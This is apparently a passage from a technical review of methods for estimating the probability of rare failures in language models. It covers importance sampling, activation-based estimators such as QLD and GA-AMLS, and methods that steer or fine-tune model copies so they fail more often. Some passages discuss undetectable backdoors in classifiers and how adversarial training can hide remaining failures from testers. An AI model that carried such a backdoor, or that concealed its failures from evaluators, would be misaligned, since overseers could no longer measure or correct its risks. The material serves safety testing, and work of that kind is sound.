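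The tester would also have had no warning. The usual check is to calculate the variance of the weights in the sample, but this variance is misleadingly small when the sample has missed the inputs with enormous weights. Chatterjee and Diaconis call this check inherently unreliable. A tester who got a zero might suspect a problem, but would have less reason to doubt an estimate based on 250 failures, even if they were the wrong ones.

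### A failure whose inputs cannot be found

The probability of some failures is easy to calculate even though no search could find an example. Wu and Hilton describe a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input. SHA-256 is a public function that turns any text into 256 bits that look random, and nobody knows a practical way to find a text with a given hash. But if we treat the bits as fair coin flips, the probability of any particular hash is 2⁻²⁵⁶, or about 10⁻⁷⁷.

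In a milder version of the example, a hash counts as a failure if its first 30 bits are all zero. The probability of this is 2⁻³⁰, or about one in a billion, which is close to the benchmark's range. Gradients don't help find a failing input, because changing a single character scrambles the whole hash. A search with 65,536 attempts would succeed in about one run in 16,000, no more often than direct sampling would. But a few lines of reasoning about the function are enough to work out the probability.

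This reasoning is only a heuristic. If the input distribution contained only 1,000 different texts, the true probability of the milder failure would almost certainly be zero, but the coin-flip argument would still give one in a billion. The argument also requires knowing that the model computes a hash, which would not be obvious from a trained network's weights.

Real models could contain something similar if someone planted it. *Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks* (Wu, 2025) cites research showing that in some settings an attacker can build a cryptographically undetectable backdoor into a machine-learning classifier. A search for inputs that trigger such a backdoor would presumably find nothing. Wu hopes that developers could use their complete record of a model's training to find the step that introduced the backdoor.

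Ordinary safety training creates a less extreme form of the same problem. In adversarial training, developers search for inputs that cause a failure and train the model to handle them properly, so the remaining failures are mostly those the search missed. If the developers then use the same search to estimate how often the model still fails, the estimate will tend to be zero whatever the true rate. Zero collapse could therefore be more common in a deployed model than the benchmark suggests, even if depth makes no difference.

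### What longer inputs do

The benchmark's strings are 21 to 34 tokens long, while real prompts often have hundreds or thousands of tokens. Each ITGIS weight is a product with one factor for each position, so small mismatches compound as prompts get longer.

The accuracy of the estimate depends on the relative second moment of the weights, R. Each draw contributes its weight to the estimate if the target wins and zero otherwise. R is the average square of these contributions divided by the square of their average, and the standard error after n draws is √((R − 1)/n) times the true probability. Suppose that each token multiplies R by 1.05. With 65,536 draws, the results are:

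| Input length | R | Standard error relative to the true probability |
|---|---|---|
| 30 tokens | 4.3 | 0.7% |
| 500 tokens | 4 × 10¹⁰ | about 770 times |

In the second case, a typical estimate would be far too low rather than 770 times too high, and a very rare estimate would be enormous.

R overestimates the number of draws needed, because a few huge weights that almost never occur can dominate it. Chatterjee and Diaconis show that the number needed is roughly e^D, where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. For a rare event, D compares the proposal with the original distribution restricted to failing inputs. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) explains that the logarithm in the definition of D dampens the influence of rare, large weights, so D can be finite even when R is infinite. With far fewer than e^D draws, the estimate is probably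 wrong for at least some quantities. *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (Sanz-Alonso, 2016) constructs examples.

The growth is slower with D than with R, but still exponential. Chatterjee and Diaconis consider using tosses of one coin to learn about another. For 500 tosses of a fair coin and a second coin that lands heads 60% of the time, their formulas give about 24,000 repetitions based on D and 300 million based on the variance. Doubling the number of tosses squares both figures.

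These calculations assume that the mismatch per token stays the same as the input gets longer, but it may not. If only the last 20 of 500 tokens affect the target and the proposal leaves the other 480 unchanged, those 480 factors are 1, and R is 1.05²⁰, or about 2.7. Agapiou, Papaspiliopoulos and colleagues (2015), in *Importance Sampling*, likewise emphasize a problem's intrinsic dimension over its nominal one. In practice, ITGIS estimates its scores from a limited number of gradients, so it would give even irrelevant tokens small random scores, which would add some variance at every position.

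The growth can also be avoided when every token matters. Suppose a failure occurs when many small contributions add up to an unusually high total. With more tokens, each one needs a smaller push to bring the total the same number of standard deviations above its mean, so the mismatch per token shrinks. Beh and colleagues analyse a version of this with normally distributed inputs, where failure means a weighted sum exceeds a threshold. With the best normally distributed proposal, D approaches about 0.42 as the failure becomes rarer, regardless of the number of dimensions. The required number of draws then hardly depends on the length of the input or the rarity of the failure, whereas direct sampling needs many more than 1/p draws.

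That result holds only if the tester knows which weighted sum matters. If the tester must estimate its direction and the error does not shrink as the failure becomes rarer, D grows without limit. Beh and colleagues also leave open whether the improvement holds for failures of other shapes. A target that wins because of a particular combination of tokens is unlike a sum exceeding a threshold, so a proposal that works on long inputs for one failure may not work for another in the same model.

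MHIS avoids the product of per-token factors because its weights depend only on the target's total score. But it has a problem with long inputs because it changes one position at a time. In a walk of 3,072 steps, it tries to change each position of a 33-token string about 93 times, but each position of a 500-token string only about six times, and only twice before it starts recording. Many tokens would still be left over from the random starting string. Keeping the same number of attempts per position would take about 15 times as many steps, and each step would take more compute because the input is longer.

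Another difficulty is that the tokens in real prompts depend on each other. ITGIS would have to be redefined, because its formula applies only to independent tokens. MHIS could be adapted to prompts from a second language model, since calculating r requires only the relative probability of two strings, but each step would also require running that model.

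## Estimating the probability from internal activations

Activation-based methods can estimate the probability of a failure even when no search has found an input that causes it. However, they rely on an assumption about the tail of a distribution, and an assumption that holds in a four-layer transformer may fail in a much larger one.

### A Gaussian for the score gap

The simplest method that Wu and Hilton tested, Gaussian Logit Difference (GLD), subtracts the highest score of any token from the target token's score on each input. The difference is zero when the target has the highest score and negative otherwise. GLD measures the mean and standard deviation of this difference over 65,536 inputs, then estimates how often a Gaussian (a bell curve) with that mean and standard deviation would reach zero. If the difference averages −10 with a standard deviation of 2, zero is five standard deviations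 above the mean, and the Gaussian gives a probability of 2.9 × 10⁻⁷.

That figure depends heavily on the shape of the curve. The Student-t distribution also has a single central peak, but its tails are heavier, and they get heavier as a parameter called the degrees of freedom decreases. With five degrees of freedom and the same mean and standard deviation, the probability is 6.6 × 10⁻⁴, about 2,300 times as high.

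GLD was barely better than a constant guess. After the fitted correction, its average Itakura–Saito loss was 2.36, 2.50 and 2.48 on the models with one, two and four layers, compared with 2.49, 2.59 and 2.62 for the best constant.

### QLD: recombining parts of recorded activations

Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) uses the whole final activation, a vector v of 512 numbers. The network multiplies v by a table of weights to get the scores, so "the target beats token i" is a linear inequality in v. The target wins if all 48,261 such inequalities hold. The activations that satisfy them form a convex region S, which means that a straight line between any two points in S stays inside it. QLD estimates the probability of landing in S as follows:

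1. Run the model on n = 65,536 random inputs and record the activations.
2. Whiten them. With μ the mean of the activations, Σ their covariance matrix and A a matrix such that AAᵀ = Σ, replace each v by u = A⁻¹(v − μ). Every direction now has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and perpendicular directions are uncorrelated.
3. Find the point of S closest to the origin, and let d be the direction towards it. If the activations were Gaussian, this point would be the likeliest activation that makes the target win.
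4. Split each u into a part a that lies along d and a remainder b that is perpendicular to it.
5. Combine the a of every input with the b of every input. This gives n², or about 4.3 billion, synthetic activations. The estimate is the share of them that lie in S.

The last step is fast because, for each b, the winning values of a form a single interval. QLD sorts the values of a once, then looks up how many fall in each interval. It also uses the same 65,536 runs for every target token.

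Suppose the target wins only when a and b are both unusually large, and each is that large on one input in 1,000. If they are independent, the target wins on one input in a million, and direct sampling with 65,536 runs would probably miss it. But about 66 of the recorded inputs have a large a and about 66 have a large b. Pairing every recorded a with every recorded b gives 4.3 billion combinations, and the target wins in about 4,300 of them. The estimate is therefore 10⁻⁶, which matches the true probability.

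Whitening makes a and b uncorrelated, but not necessarily independent. If b is large on one in 100 of the inputs with a large a, the true probability is 10⁻⁵ and the estimate of 10⁻⁶ is ten times too low. If b is large on one in 100,000 of them, the true probability is 10⁻⁸ and the estimate is 100 times too high. Recombination discards the information that would distinguish these cases.

QLD also gains little unless a and b contribute about equally to the event. In Wu and Hilton's example, a and b are independent Gaussians and the event has probability p. If the event depends on a alone, QLD needs about 1/p samples to detect it, as many as direct sampling. It needs about p^(−1/2) samples if a and b contribute equally, and about p^(−5/9) if b counts twice as much as a. For p = 10⁻⁹, these are about a billion, 32,000 and 100,000 samples respectively. Equal contributions are hard to get because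 a has one dimension and b has 511, so the choice of d matters a lot.

When Wu and Hilton gave QLD many more samples than its normal budget, its accuracy improved but levelled off below that of the search methods. An uneven split only adds noise, which enough samples would remove. The remaining error is bias, which they attribute to the independence assumption.

The assumption is deliberate. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) proposes estimating hard-to-compute quantities by treating unknown correlations as zero, and QLD is an early attempt to apply that idea.

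### GA-AMLS: a small probability as a product of larger ones

Parulekar and Liu replace the recombination with a gradual walk into the tail. Their method, Gradient Activation Adaptive Multilevel Splitting (GA-AMLS), assigns each activation a margin, the target's score minus the highest score of any other token. The target wins when the margin reaches zero. Between a typical margin and zero, the method sets a series of rising thresholds L₁, L₂, and so on, up to L_K = 0, and uses the identity

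Pr(margin ≥ 0) = Pr(margin ≥ L₁) × Pr(margin ≥ L₂ | margin ≥ L₁) × … × Pr(margin ≥ 0 | margin ≥ L_(K−1))

Each factor is large enough to measure by counting. GA-AMLS starts with 2,000 whitened activations from ordinary inputs and sets the first threshold so that 40% of them are above it. It discards the rest and copies the remaining activations until there are 2,000 again. It then moves the copies at random, without letting any fall below the threshold, so that they spread out over the region above it. The next threshold again keeps 40%. A probability of 10⁻⁵ takes about 13 rounds and 10⁻⁹ takes about 23, since 0.4²³ is about 10⁻⁹.

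The moves have to follow some distribution of activations, or the copies would drift to places no real input could reach. GA-AMLS uses a fitted distribution π, which Parulekar and Liu call the prior. It treats the 512 whitened coordinates as independent and gives each a Student-t distribution with five degrees of freedom. A proposed move is

u′ = u + h∇log π(u) + √(2h) ξ

where h is the step size and ξ is Gaussian noise. The gradient term pulls each copy back towards typical activations. The method rejects a move that falls below the threshold, and accepts other moves with a probability that keeps the copies distributed according to π. Each copy gets 900 attempted moves per round.

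With ideal sampling, the average estimate would equal the probability of the event under π. But π is only a model of the activations that real inputs produce, and any mismatch in the far tail biases the estimate. GA-AMLS therefore also relies on independence, as Parulekar and Liu acknowledge, although its prior can be replaced with a better one. Both methods also have the weakness that an activation in S may not correspond to any string of tokens.

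### Error profiles on the benchmark

QLD mostly overestimates, and by the largest factors for the rarest events. On the one-layer model, its loss at α = 1.5, which penalizes over- and underestimates equally, is 139 for targets with fewer than 20 hits in the reference runs and 14 for those with at least 2,000. If every estimate were too high by the same factor, these losses would correspond to factors of about 5,000 and 80, and those on the four-layer model to about 2,500 and 50. An overestimate of 5,000 times would turn a probability of 2 × 10⁻⁹ into 10⁻⁵. Because 65,536 ordinary runs without a failure already give an upper bound of 4.6 × 10⁻⁵, QLD adds less for the rarest events than one might expect from its billions of synthetic samples.

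GA-AMLS is less biased. Its estimates centre more closely on the reference probabilities, but they scatter more widely from token to token, and some are far too low. To separate this scatter from ordinary sampling noise, Parulekar and Liu ran both methods five times on each of 264 targets:

| Spread, in powers of ten | QLD | GA-AMLS |
|---|---|---|
| Between tokens (standard deviation, range over settings) | 0.6 to 1.8 | 0.7 to 3.1 |
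| Between runs for one token (median standard deviation, highest setting) | 0.04 | 0.10 |

Run-to-run variation made up at most 1.2% of the error variance in any setting. Twenty-four of the targets were included because GA-AMLS had badly underestimated them, which may have widened its range. Eight of the ten settings used the two-layer model, so the comparison provides almost no information on whether the spread changes with depth.

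The severe underestimates seem to come from the prior. Parulekar and Liu checked whether the copies had too little time to spread out, and found that their margins became nearly unrelated to the starting values after a few dozen of the 900 moves. They then varied the thickness of the prior's tails on the two-layer model, with 12 targets from each of three input distributions. On hexadecimal strings, the hardest inputs, the share of estimates at least 1,000 times too low was:

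| Prior | Estimates at least 1,000 times too low |
|---|---|
| Student-t, 3 degrees of freedom | 0% |
| Student-t, 5 degrees of freedom (the default) | 8% |
| Student-t, 10 degrees of freedom | 50% |
| Gaussian | 92% |

The tails made much less difference on English words and on Python code ending in a colon. With 12 targets, 8% is a single token, so the test can't show that three degrees of freedom are better than five. The difference between one token and eleven is much harder to attribute to chance, and it means that the right prior depends on the inputs and presumably also on the model.

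A related test replaced the independent coordinates with a joint Student-t distribution, in which the coordinates tend to be extreme together. This removed the one remaining severe underestimate on the hexadecimal strings. That is again only one token, but it is consistent with the independence assumption causing some of the errors.

### The winner depends on the cost of underestimating

QLD does better at α = 2, where the loss penalizes underestimates more, because it tends to overestimate, while GA-AMLS sometimes greatly underestimates. The table shows losses averaged over the input distributions, with each weighted equally.

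| Loss setting | Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α = 1.5 | QLD | 67 | 54 | 47 |
| α = 1.5 | GA-AMLS | 17 | 51 | 28 |
| α = 2 | QLD | 8 | 2,017 | 857 |
| α = 2 | GA-AMLS | 670 | 20,500 | 4,547 |

The individual results are more one-sided than the averages. GA-AMLS has the lower loss in 20 of the 24 combinations of model and input distribution at α = 1.5, and QLD has the lower loss in all 24 at α = 2. The averages on the two-layer model are nearly tied because GA-AMLS has a loss of 273 on the hexadecimal strings. Without those strings, GA-AMLS averages about 19 and QLD averages 52.

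Parulekar and Liu suggest that QLD's upward bias can serve as a safety margin when missing a failure would be disastrous. But the margin would be very large. In 16 of the 24 settings, QLD's loss at α = 2 is between 3 and 7, and a uniform overestimate of about 400 times would produce a loss of 5. The margin is also unreliable, because some of QLD's estimates on hexadecimal strings with the two-layer model must be far too low. Its loss there is 14,600, which no plausible overestimate could produce, since even a thousandfold overestimate would give a loss of only about 6.

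### Why the two papers rank the methods differently

Wu and Hilton ranked both search methods above QLD, which had corrected losses of 1.70, 2.09 and 2.16 on the three models. Parulekar and Liu scored uncorrected estimates and found that QLD performed far better than both search methods.

Most of the difference probably comes from the fitted correction. A search that returns zero is still informative because it tends to fail on the rarest targets, and the small positive number that replaces the zero is often a reasonable guess for those targets. Wu and Hilton's ranking therefore measures how well a method's output distinguishes common events from rare ones after the correction has set the scale.

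Without the correction, estimates of zero stay at zero, and the loss penalizes them heavily for all but the rarest targets. Parulekar and Liu's ranking is closer to what a developer would see with a large model, where no such correction is available. The choice of loss alone doesn't explain the reversal, because Wu and Hilton got the same order with squared error on a base-10 log scale, again after a fitted correction.

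An unknown part of the change came from repairing the bug, which was in the routine that finds the direction d. That routine repeatedly moves a point until it satisfies all the inequalities for the target to win. It was meant to ignore tiny violations, but the public code treated some inequalities that did hold as violated. Wu and Hilton knew of minor bugs in this tolerance and expected them to have no effect. Parulekar and Liu report that the repair improved QLD's results. Rerunning the repaired code with the fitted correction would show how much of Wu and Hilton's ranking still holds.

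David Matolcsi, whom Wu and Hilton thank for theoretical contributions, read their result as evidence against the research programme behind QLD, because QLD did worse than the baseline. He didn't regret the experiment or consider it conclusive, since these were only the first tests, but he objected to counting it in the programme's favour. I think the later results weaken his reading but don't overturn it. QLD beats searches that return zero, but its raw estimates are still often wrong by factors of hundreds, and taking more samples doesn't correct them.

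The two sets of results also support opposite conclusions about whether QLD improves with depth for the same three models. QLD's corrected loss rises from one layer to four, while its uncorrected loss at α = 1.5 falls from 67 to 47. Both could be true if, in deeper models, QLD overestimates less overall but its estimates are less informative about which events are rarest. The bug could also have affected the three models differently.

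### Outlier activations

Large language models often have a few activations that are far larger than the rest. Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022) found in *LLM.int8()* that these outliers spread as models grow. They counted a dimension as an outlier feature if its values reached a magnitude of 6 in at least a quarter of the layers and at 6% of the token positions. At about 6.7 billion parameters, outliers appeared in every layer and at three quarters of the positions. A single sequence contained about 150,000 outlier values, all in six dimensions. Setting these dimensions to zero increased the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, by 600% to 1,000%.

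*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a more extreme and much rarer kind. In Meta's LLaMA2-7B, the largest activation in a middle layer was about 2,600, while the median was 0.2. These massive activations occur in a few fixed dimensions and at particular tokens, usually the first token and sometimes punctuation. Their values are nearly constant across inputs. The model broke down when Sun and colleagues set these activations to zero, but worked as before when they used the activations' average values instead.

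A large constant value does not harm QLD or GA-AMLS, because whitening subtracts the mean. Massive activations also shrink in the last few layers, and both methods use only the final token's activations at the end of the network. Parulekar and Liu found that a few dimensions already vary far more than the others in the benchmark's small models, and whitening largely evens out these differences.

Dependence between dimensions is harder to remove, and outliers may create it. Most current models repeatedly divide each activation vector by its overall size, a step called normalization, so a large value in one dimension shrinks all the others. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, argue that outliers serve to produce this shrinkage. In the models they studied, the normalization step gives the outlier dimensions tiny weights, such as 0.006 where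 the average is about 1, so these dimensions contribute little to the result directly and mainly control the size of the others.

QLD's bias could reverse if a and b sometimes grow in magnitude together. Suppose they are independent Gaussians with standard deviation 1 on 99% of inputs, but a shared factor doubles both on the other 1%, leaving them uncorrelated. If the target wins when a + b exceeds 10, its true probability is about 2 × 10⁻⁶, and nearly all of it comes from the inputs where both are doubled. Most of QLD's estimate comes from pairing a doubled value with an ordinary one, and the estimate is about 10⁻⁷, some twenty times too low. A developer who trusted QLD to overestimate the risk because it did so on small models would then underestimate it. Nobody has measured whether activations in large models behave this way in the relevant tails. If they do, a joint Student-t prior would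 be a natural choice for GA-AMLS, since it is equivalent to a Gaussian with a random shared scale.

Size alone doesn't determine how severe the outliers are. Among the large open models that Qiu and colleagues compared, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B has massive activations above 1,000. The largest activation is only 38.5 in Qwen3-Next, which adds a learned gate to the attention layers. OpenAI's GPT-OSS has no massive activations, and its attention uses a learned bias that serves the same function. All of these models still have a few dimensions with large values across most tokens, the kind that Dettmers and colleagues described.

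Training experiments by Qiu and colleagues, mostly on models with two billion parameters, suggest that developers can reduce both kinds. A standard model had a peak activation of about 6,000. Gated attention lowered it to 2,800, and adding a gate after each normalization step lowered it to 430. Predictions improved slightly each time. Clipping the standard model's activations at 100 made training fail. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) describes Outlier-Safe Pre-Training, which combines three changes to the training recipe and eliminated outliers in models with 1.4 billion parameters. Changing only the optimizer, the algorithm that updates the weights, was not enough.

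A recent model with 200 billion parameters could therefore suit activation-based estimation better than an older one with seven billion. This is another reason to compare sizes within a model ladder that has a fixed architecture, since a new kind of gate could change the pattern of errors as much as a tenfold increase in size.

### Wider activations

Wider models also make the variance of activations harder to estimate. The benchmark's activations have 512 dimensions and those of Llama-3.1-8B have 4,096, so 65,536 samples provide 128 samples per dimension for the benchmark but only 16 for Llama. Even if the activations were perfectly Gaussian, random-matrix theory implies that the measured variance would be off by up to about 18% in some directions with 512 dimensions, and by up to about 56% with 4,096. GA-AMLS would carry this error into its estimates, because its prior assumes the same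 scale in every whitened direction. Restoring the ratio of 128 samples per dimension would only require eight times as many samples.

The GA-AMLS prior uses independent Student-t coordinates, but a sum of many independent heavy-tailed numbers is close to Gaussian. Excess kurtosis, a common measure of heavy tails, is 6 for a single coordinate with five degrees of freedom, but about 0.01 for an even mixture of 512 coordinates and 0.001 for one of 4,096. If the direction that makes the target win is spread over many coordinates, the prior is nearly Gaussian along that direction, and a Gaussian prior failed on 92% of the hexadecimal targets. Lower degrees of freedom would help only partly. A joint Student-t distribution avoids this problem because its tails are equally heavy in every direction, regardless of the number of dimensions.

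There is also a serious argument that width should help. Each neuron in a wide network adds up many small contributions, and by the central limit theorem such sums tend towards a Gaussian. The wider the network, the smaller the deviations from a Gaussian, and the easier it should be to describe the activations with a few statistics. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into a working method for multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), simple networks that alternate matrix multiplications with a fixed nonlinear function.

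Their method, cumulant propagation, starts from the known cumulants of the input and uses the weights to calculate how each layer changes them, without running any inputs through the network. Cumulants are statistics that describe a distribution's shape. The first-order cumulants are the means, and the second-order ones are the variances and covariances. Higher-order cumulants are zero for a Gaussian and measure departures from it. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* introduced the technique, so this is a second test of the research programme behind QLD, with far more favourable results than the first.

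The method's mean squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/nᴷ, where n is the network's width and K is the highest order of cumulant the method keeps. Wu and colleagues prove this for networks with random weights, a fixed number of layers and polynomial nonlinear functions, and their experiments with other nonlinear functions agree. In networks of width 256 with four hidden layers, the most efficient versions of the method beat direct sampling by a factor of roughly 10 to 100 for the same amount of computation.

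They also tested rare events, defined as an output neuron's input exceeding 3. With cumulants up to third order and as much computation as 5,695 ordinary samples, the method had a relative error below 30% for probabilities around 2 × 10⁻⁶. It outperformed every alternative down to almost 2 × 10⁻⁸, though at low enough probabilities no method did much better than always estimating zero. For the alternative that closely resembles GLD, most of the error came from ignoring the third- and higher-order cumulants. A Gaussian therefore approximated the tail poorly even in a random network, where the theory suits it best.

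The theorem guarantees little about rare events because it bounds the absolute error. Ignoring constants, 1/nᴷ for a width of 256 and third-order cumulants gives a typical error of about 2 × 10⁻⁴, far larger than the probabilities in question. The good results for rare events come from experiments at one width and one depth.

Wu and colleagues conjecture that the method's error grows with depth and shrinks with width, as (L/n)ᴷ, where L is the number of hidden layers and n is the width. Their measurements roughly agree. With eight hidden layers at width 256, the method did worse than direct sampling once it included fourth-order cumulants. Large language models are both deeper and wider than small ones, so the two effects could cancel. L/n is 4/512, or 1/128, for the benchmark's four-layer model, and it is the same for Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers and a width of 4,096. The formula was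 not meant for transformers, but if it held for them even roughly, estimation would be no easier for Llama-3.1-8B than for the four-layer model, and harder than for the one- and two-layer models.

A more basic limit is that training gives the weights structure. Neurons take on related functions, so their contributions are no longer independent, and a rare failure may depend on the structure that the Gaussian approximation leaves out. Real prompts also lack the simple mathematical description of a Gaussian input. Wu and colleagues expect their method to work poorly once training is under way. They suggest separating the weights into a structured part and a random part, and think that finding the structured part will probably require a record of how training produced it.

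## Measuring rare completions in larger models

There is evidence from much larger models for the case where the prompt is fixed and the model samples its tokens at random. In 2026, researchers described six methods for estimating how often a given prompt leads to a rare kind of completion, and they have tried five of them on models with billions of parameters. They have run a few of these methods on both a small and a large model, which is the closest anyone has come to observing whether an error profile stays the same as model size increases.

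### Steering a model towards failure

For completions, the proposal distribution in importance sampling is usually a copy of the model under test, altered to fail more often. Angell and colleagues alter the model by activation steering. They collect examples of safe and unsafe behaviour, average the activations in a hidden layer over each group, and subtract one average from the other. Adding a multiple of this difference to the activations while the model generates an answer makes unsafe answers more common.

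Strong steering also produces answers that the original model would hardly ever give. The importance weight of an answer has one factor per token, so mismatches compound as they do with long inputs. To limit this, Angell and colleagues can blend the two models' probabilities for each token, or let the steered model write only the first few tokens and have the original model finish, which makes all later factors equal to 1. They try combinations of these settings on a tenth of the requests, then use the best combination for every request.

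On harmful requests, hallucination and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), the method matched direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer completions. For probabilities around 10⁻⁴, 500 completions were enough. The comparison can't check much smaller probabilities, because the reference rate for each request comes from counting failures in 10,000 completions, and its smallest nonzero value is 10⁻⁴. Even ten failures, a rate of 10⁻³, leave a 95% interval from 4.8 × 10⁻⁴ to 1.8 × 10⁻³.

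Angell and colleagues left out requests that had no failures in the reference. This distorts the comparison near the limit, much as the cut-off at 10⁻⁹ does in the random-input benchmark. If a request with a true probability of 10⁻⁵ happens to produce a failure, its reference is at least ten times too high. Estimates far below the limit have no reference. For one request to Phi-4, the method gave a probability of 5 × 10⁻¹², which would take trillions of completions to confirm.

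### Event scarcity and weight dispersion

A proposal can be poor because it rarely fails or because it fails in the wrong ways. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* separates the two in a formula for the variance of the estimate. With μ the true probability, N the number of completions and r the share of the proposal's completions that fail,

variance = (μ²/N) · [(1 − r)/r + χ²/r]

The first term is event scarcity. In direct sampling, only this term matters, because r equals μ and χ² is zero. The second term is weight dispersion. χ² is calculated by squaring each failing completion's share of all failures in the original model, dividing by its share of failures in the proposal, adding up the results and subtracting 1. It is zero when the shares match and very large when completions that make up much of the original model's failures have only a tiny share in the proposal.

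Suppose a model fails once in a million completions, and 90% of its failures are threats and 10% are insults. We estimate its failure rate by importance sampling, using 1,000 completions from a proposal distribution that fails half the time. If the proposal's failures had the same mix of threats and insults as the model's, the relative standard error would be about 3%. But if only one in 10,000 of the proposal's failures is a threat, the χ² divergence between the two mixes is about 8,100, and the relative standard error rises to about 400%.

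The tester would probably not notice. About 95% of such tests contain roughly 500 insults and no threats. If the insults have similar weights, the estimate is 10⁻⁷ with an apparent error of 3%, although the true probability is ten times higher. Most of the remaining tests contain a single threat and give an estimate about 18 times too high. Estimating χ² from the sample doesn't help, for the same reason that the variance of the weights is an unreliable check.

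Liu and colleagues found that importance sampling can be accurate for one definition of failure but underestimate the rate for a broader one. They used TinyStories-33M, a model with 33 million parameters that writes children's stories, and defined a failure as a story that scores above a toxicity threshold. With the original threshold, importance sampling with a steered model gave an estimate within about 3% of the reference. They then lowered the threshold and reused the same samples. For the broadest definition, the estimate was 1.21 × 10⁻⁴, while the reference, based on about 300 failures, was 2.89 × 10⁻⁴. The steered model had produced mostly extreme stories and too few of the milder ones that now counted as failures.

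### Training a copy to fail

Activation steering requires examples of the unwanted behaviour, and tuning it requires actual failures, which are hard to find when they are very rare. Iterative Unalignment avoids this by training a copy of the model to fail. The training raises a surrogate, a quantity that gives useful guidance even when no failure occurs. If the failure is a certain token appearing anywhere in the completion, the surrogate is that token's average log-probability over all steps. A penalty limits how far the copy's next-token probabilities move from the original model's. The penalty becomes stronger when the observed importance weights are too uneven and weaker when they are even.

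The penalty is a Kullback–Leibler divergence that depends mostly on completions the copy writes often, so a small sample can measure it. It limits how much the copy concentrates on a few easy ways of failing, but it can't recover a way of failing that the surrogate misses. A surrogate that is too broad does less harm because it only wastes some samples on completions that aren't failures. If the failure is an agent gaining special permissions and deleting important data, the surrogate could be the probability of a delete command, which every such failure must contain.

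The experiments cover 319 events on OpenAI's GPT-2 Small, with about 120 million parameters, and Google's Gemma-2, with 2.6 billion. Most of the events are the appearance of a given token, chosen because its reference probability can be estimated without counting how often it appears. At each step of an ordinary completion, the model assigns the token some probability of coming next. Adding up these probabilities until the token first appears gives an estimate that is right on average, even if the token never appears. With about a million completions, the reference for an event of probability 1.1 × 10⁻⁹ on Gemma-2 has a standard error of 1.3%. Counting would take about 10¹¹ completions to reach a standard error of 10%.

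Methods are compared mainly by how many completions they need for 95% of repeated estimates to be within a factor of ten of the reference. For ten events on GPT-2 Small with probabilities between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷ and completions of ten tokens, Iterative Unalignment needed 349 on average and direct sampling needed 87 million. Training the copy takes another 38,400 completions. Including training, each estimate took less than four minutes on one graphics processor, compared with more than four days for direct sampling. The saving at this rarity was more than 800-fold for completions of 10, 30 and 50 tokens, at every level of accuracy shown.

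Such estimates are still rough. With only 128 completions after training, the 95th-percentile error averaged 1.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 15, for events with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁷.

The savings are also smaller for more complicated events. When three given tokens had to appear in a fixed order, the largest saving was 35-fold, for an event of probability 1.25 × 10⁻⁶. When they could appear in any order, it was 11-fold, for an event of probability 3.7 × 10⁻⁶. For events of this kind with probabilities of about 10⁻⁴ or more, direct sampling took less compute because it needs no training. A harmful answer can take many more forms than three tokens in any order, and no surrogate matches it as closely as a token's own probability matches the appearance of that token.

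### Methods that keep the original model

Weighted Ensemble sampling, the method of Liu and colleagues, generates every token with the unmodified model but continues promising beginnings more times. It keeps a fixed number of partial completions, each with a weight. Every few tokens, it sorts them into groups and adjusts the groups to about the same size.

Suppose 1,000 partial stories start with weights of 1/1,000 each, and 990 look harmless while ten look ominous. Weighted Ensemble gives each group 500 places and fills them by drawing from that group with replacement. Each ominous story gets about 50 copies, while the harmless group shrinks from 990 places to 500. Each ominous copy has a weight of 0.01/500 and each harmless one has a weight of 0.99/500, so neither group's total weight changes. The estimate is the total weight of the completions that end in failure. Parulekar and Liu use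 a related splitting method, but they copy activations and rely on a fitted distribution. Weighted Ensemble copies text the model has written, and its estimates are right on average no matter how it forms the groups.

The choice of grouping affects the variance of the estimate. The toxicity score of a story's first few words is a poor predictor of how the story will end, so Liu and colleagues first group the stories by the model's internal activations and switch to the score later. They tested this on TinyStories-33M with 14,336 completions per estimate, for an event with a reference probability of 1.24 × 10⁻⁵. The two best groupings were about twice as efficient as direct sampling. They gave an estimate of zero in only 3% to 6% of runs, whereas direct sampling with the same number of completions would do so about 84% of the time. Grouping by toxicity score alone was less efficient than direct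 sampling.

Liu and colleagues average the estimates from 40 runs and report errors in that average of 1% and 4% for those two groupings and 35% for importance sampling with a steered model. Weighted Ensemble's apparent advantage in accuracy could be chance. Individual estimates vary so much that the average has a standard error of about 26% for Weighted Ensemble and 47% for the steered model. The reference value adds another 28% because it is based on only 13 failures.

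Dorman and colleagues also leave the model unchanged, but sample from a tilted distribution over whole completions. They give each completion x a score φ(x), such as a readability index, and define

p_λ(x) ∝ p(x) · exp(−λφ(x))

Changing λ makes extreme scores more common. Dorman and colleagues sample from the resulting distribution with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, as MHIS does. Each step of the random walk, or Markov chain, cuts the current completion at a random point and regenerates the rest with the model. They run chains with several values of λ and combine them by solving for all the unknown scale factors together.

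They applied the method to TinyStories-8M, which has eight million parameters, and did not test it on a large model. Their references come from direct sampling, which runs out in the far tails. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* includes a test on GPT-2 Small with known answers:

| True probability of the token appearing | Estimate from tilted sampling | Estimate from Iterative Unalignment |
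|---|---|---|
| 6.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 6.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 6.2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 7.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 7.5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 0 | 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 0 | 9.4 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 1.4 × 10⁻⁸ | 0 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁸ |

Tilted sampling found no instance of the three rarest events in 128,000 completions per token, another case of zero collapse. Its chains can pass the standard convergence check without reaching the event. But the developers of a rival method ran this test, and they used the same range of tilt strengths (λ) for every token. A stronger tilt for the rarer tokens might have found some of these events, so a probability of 10⁻⁵ may not be a fixed limit of the method.

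### Extrapolating from amplified models

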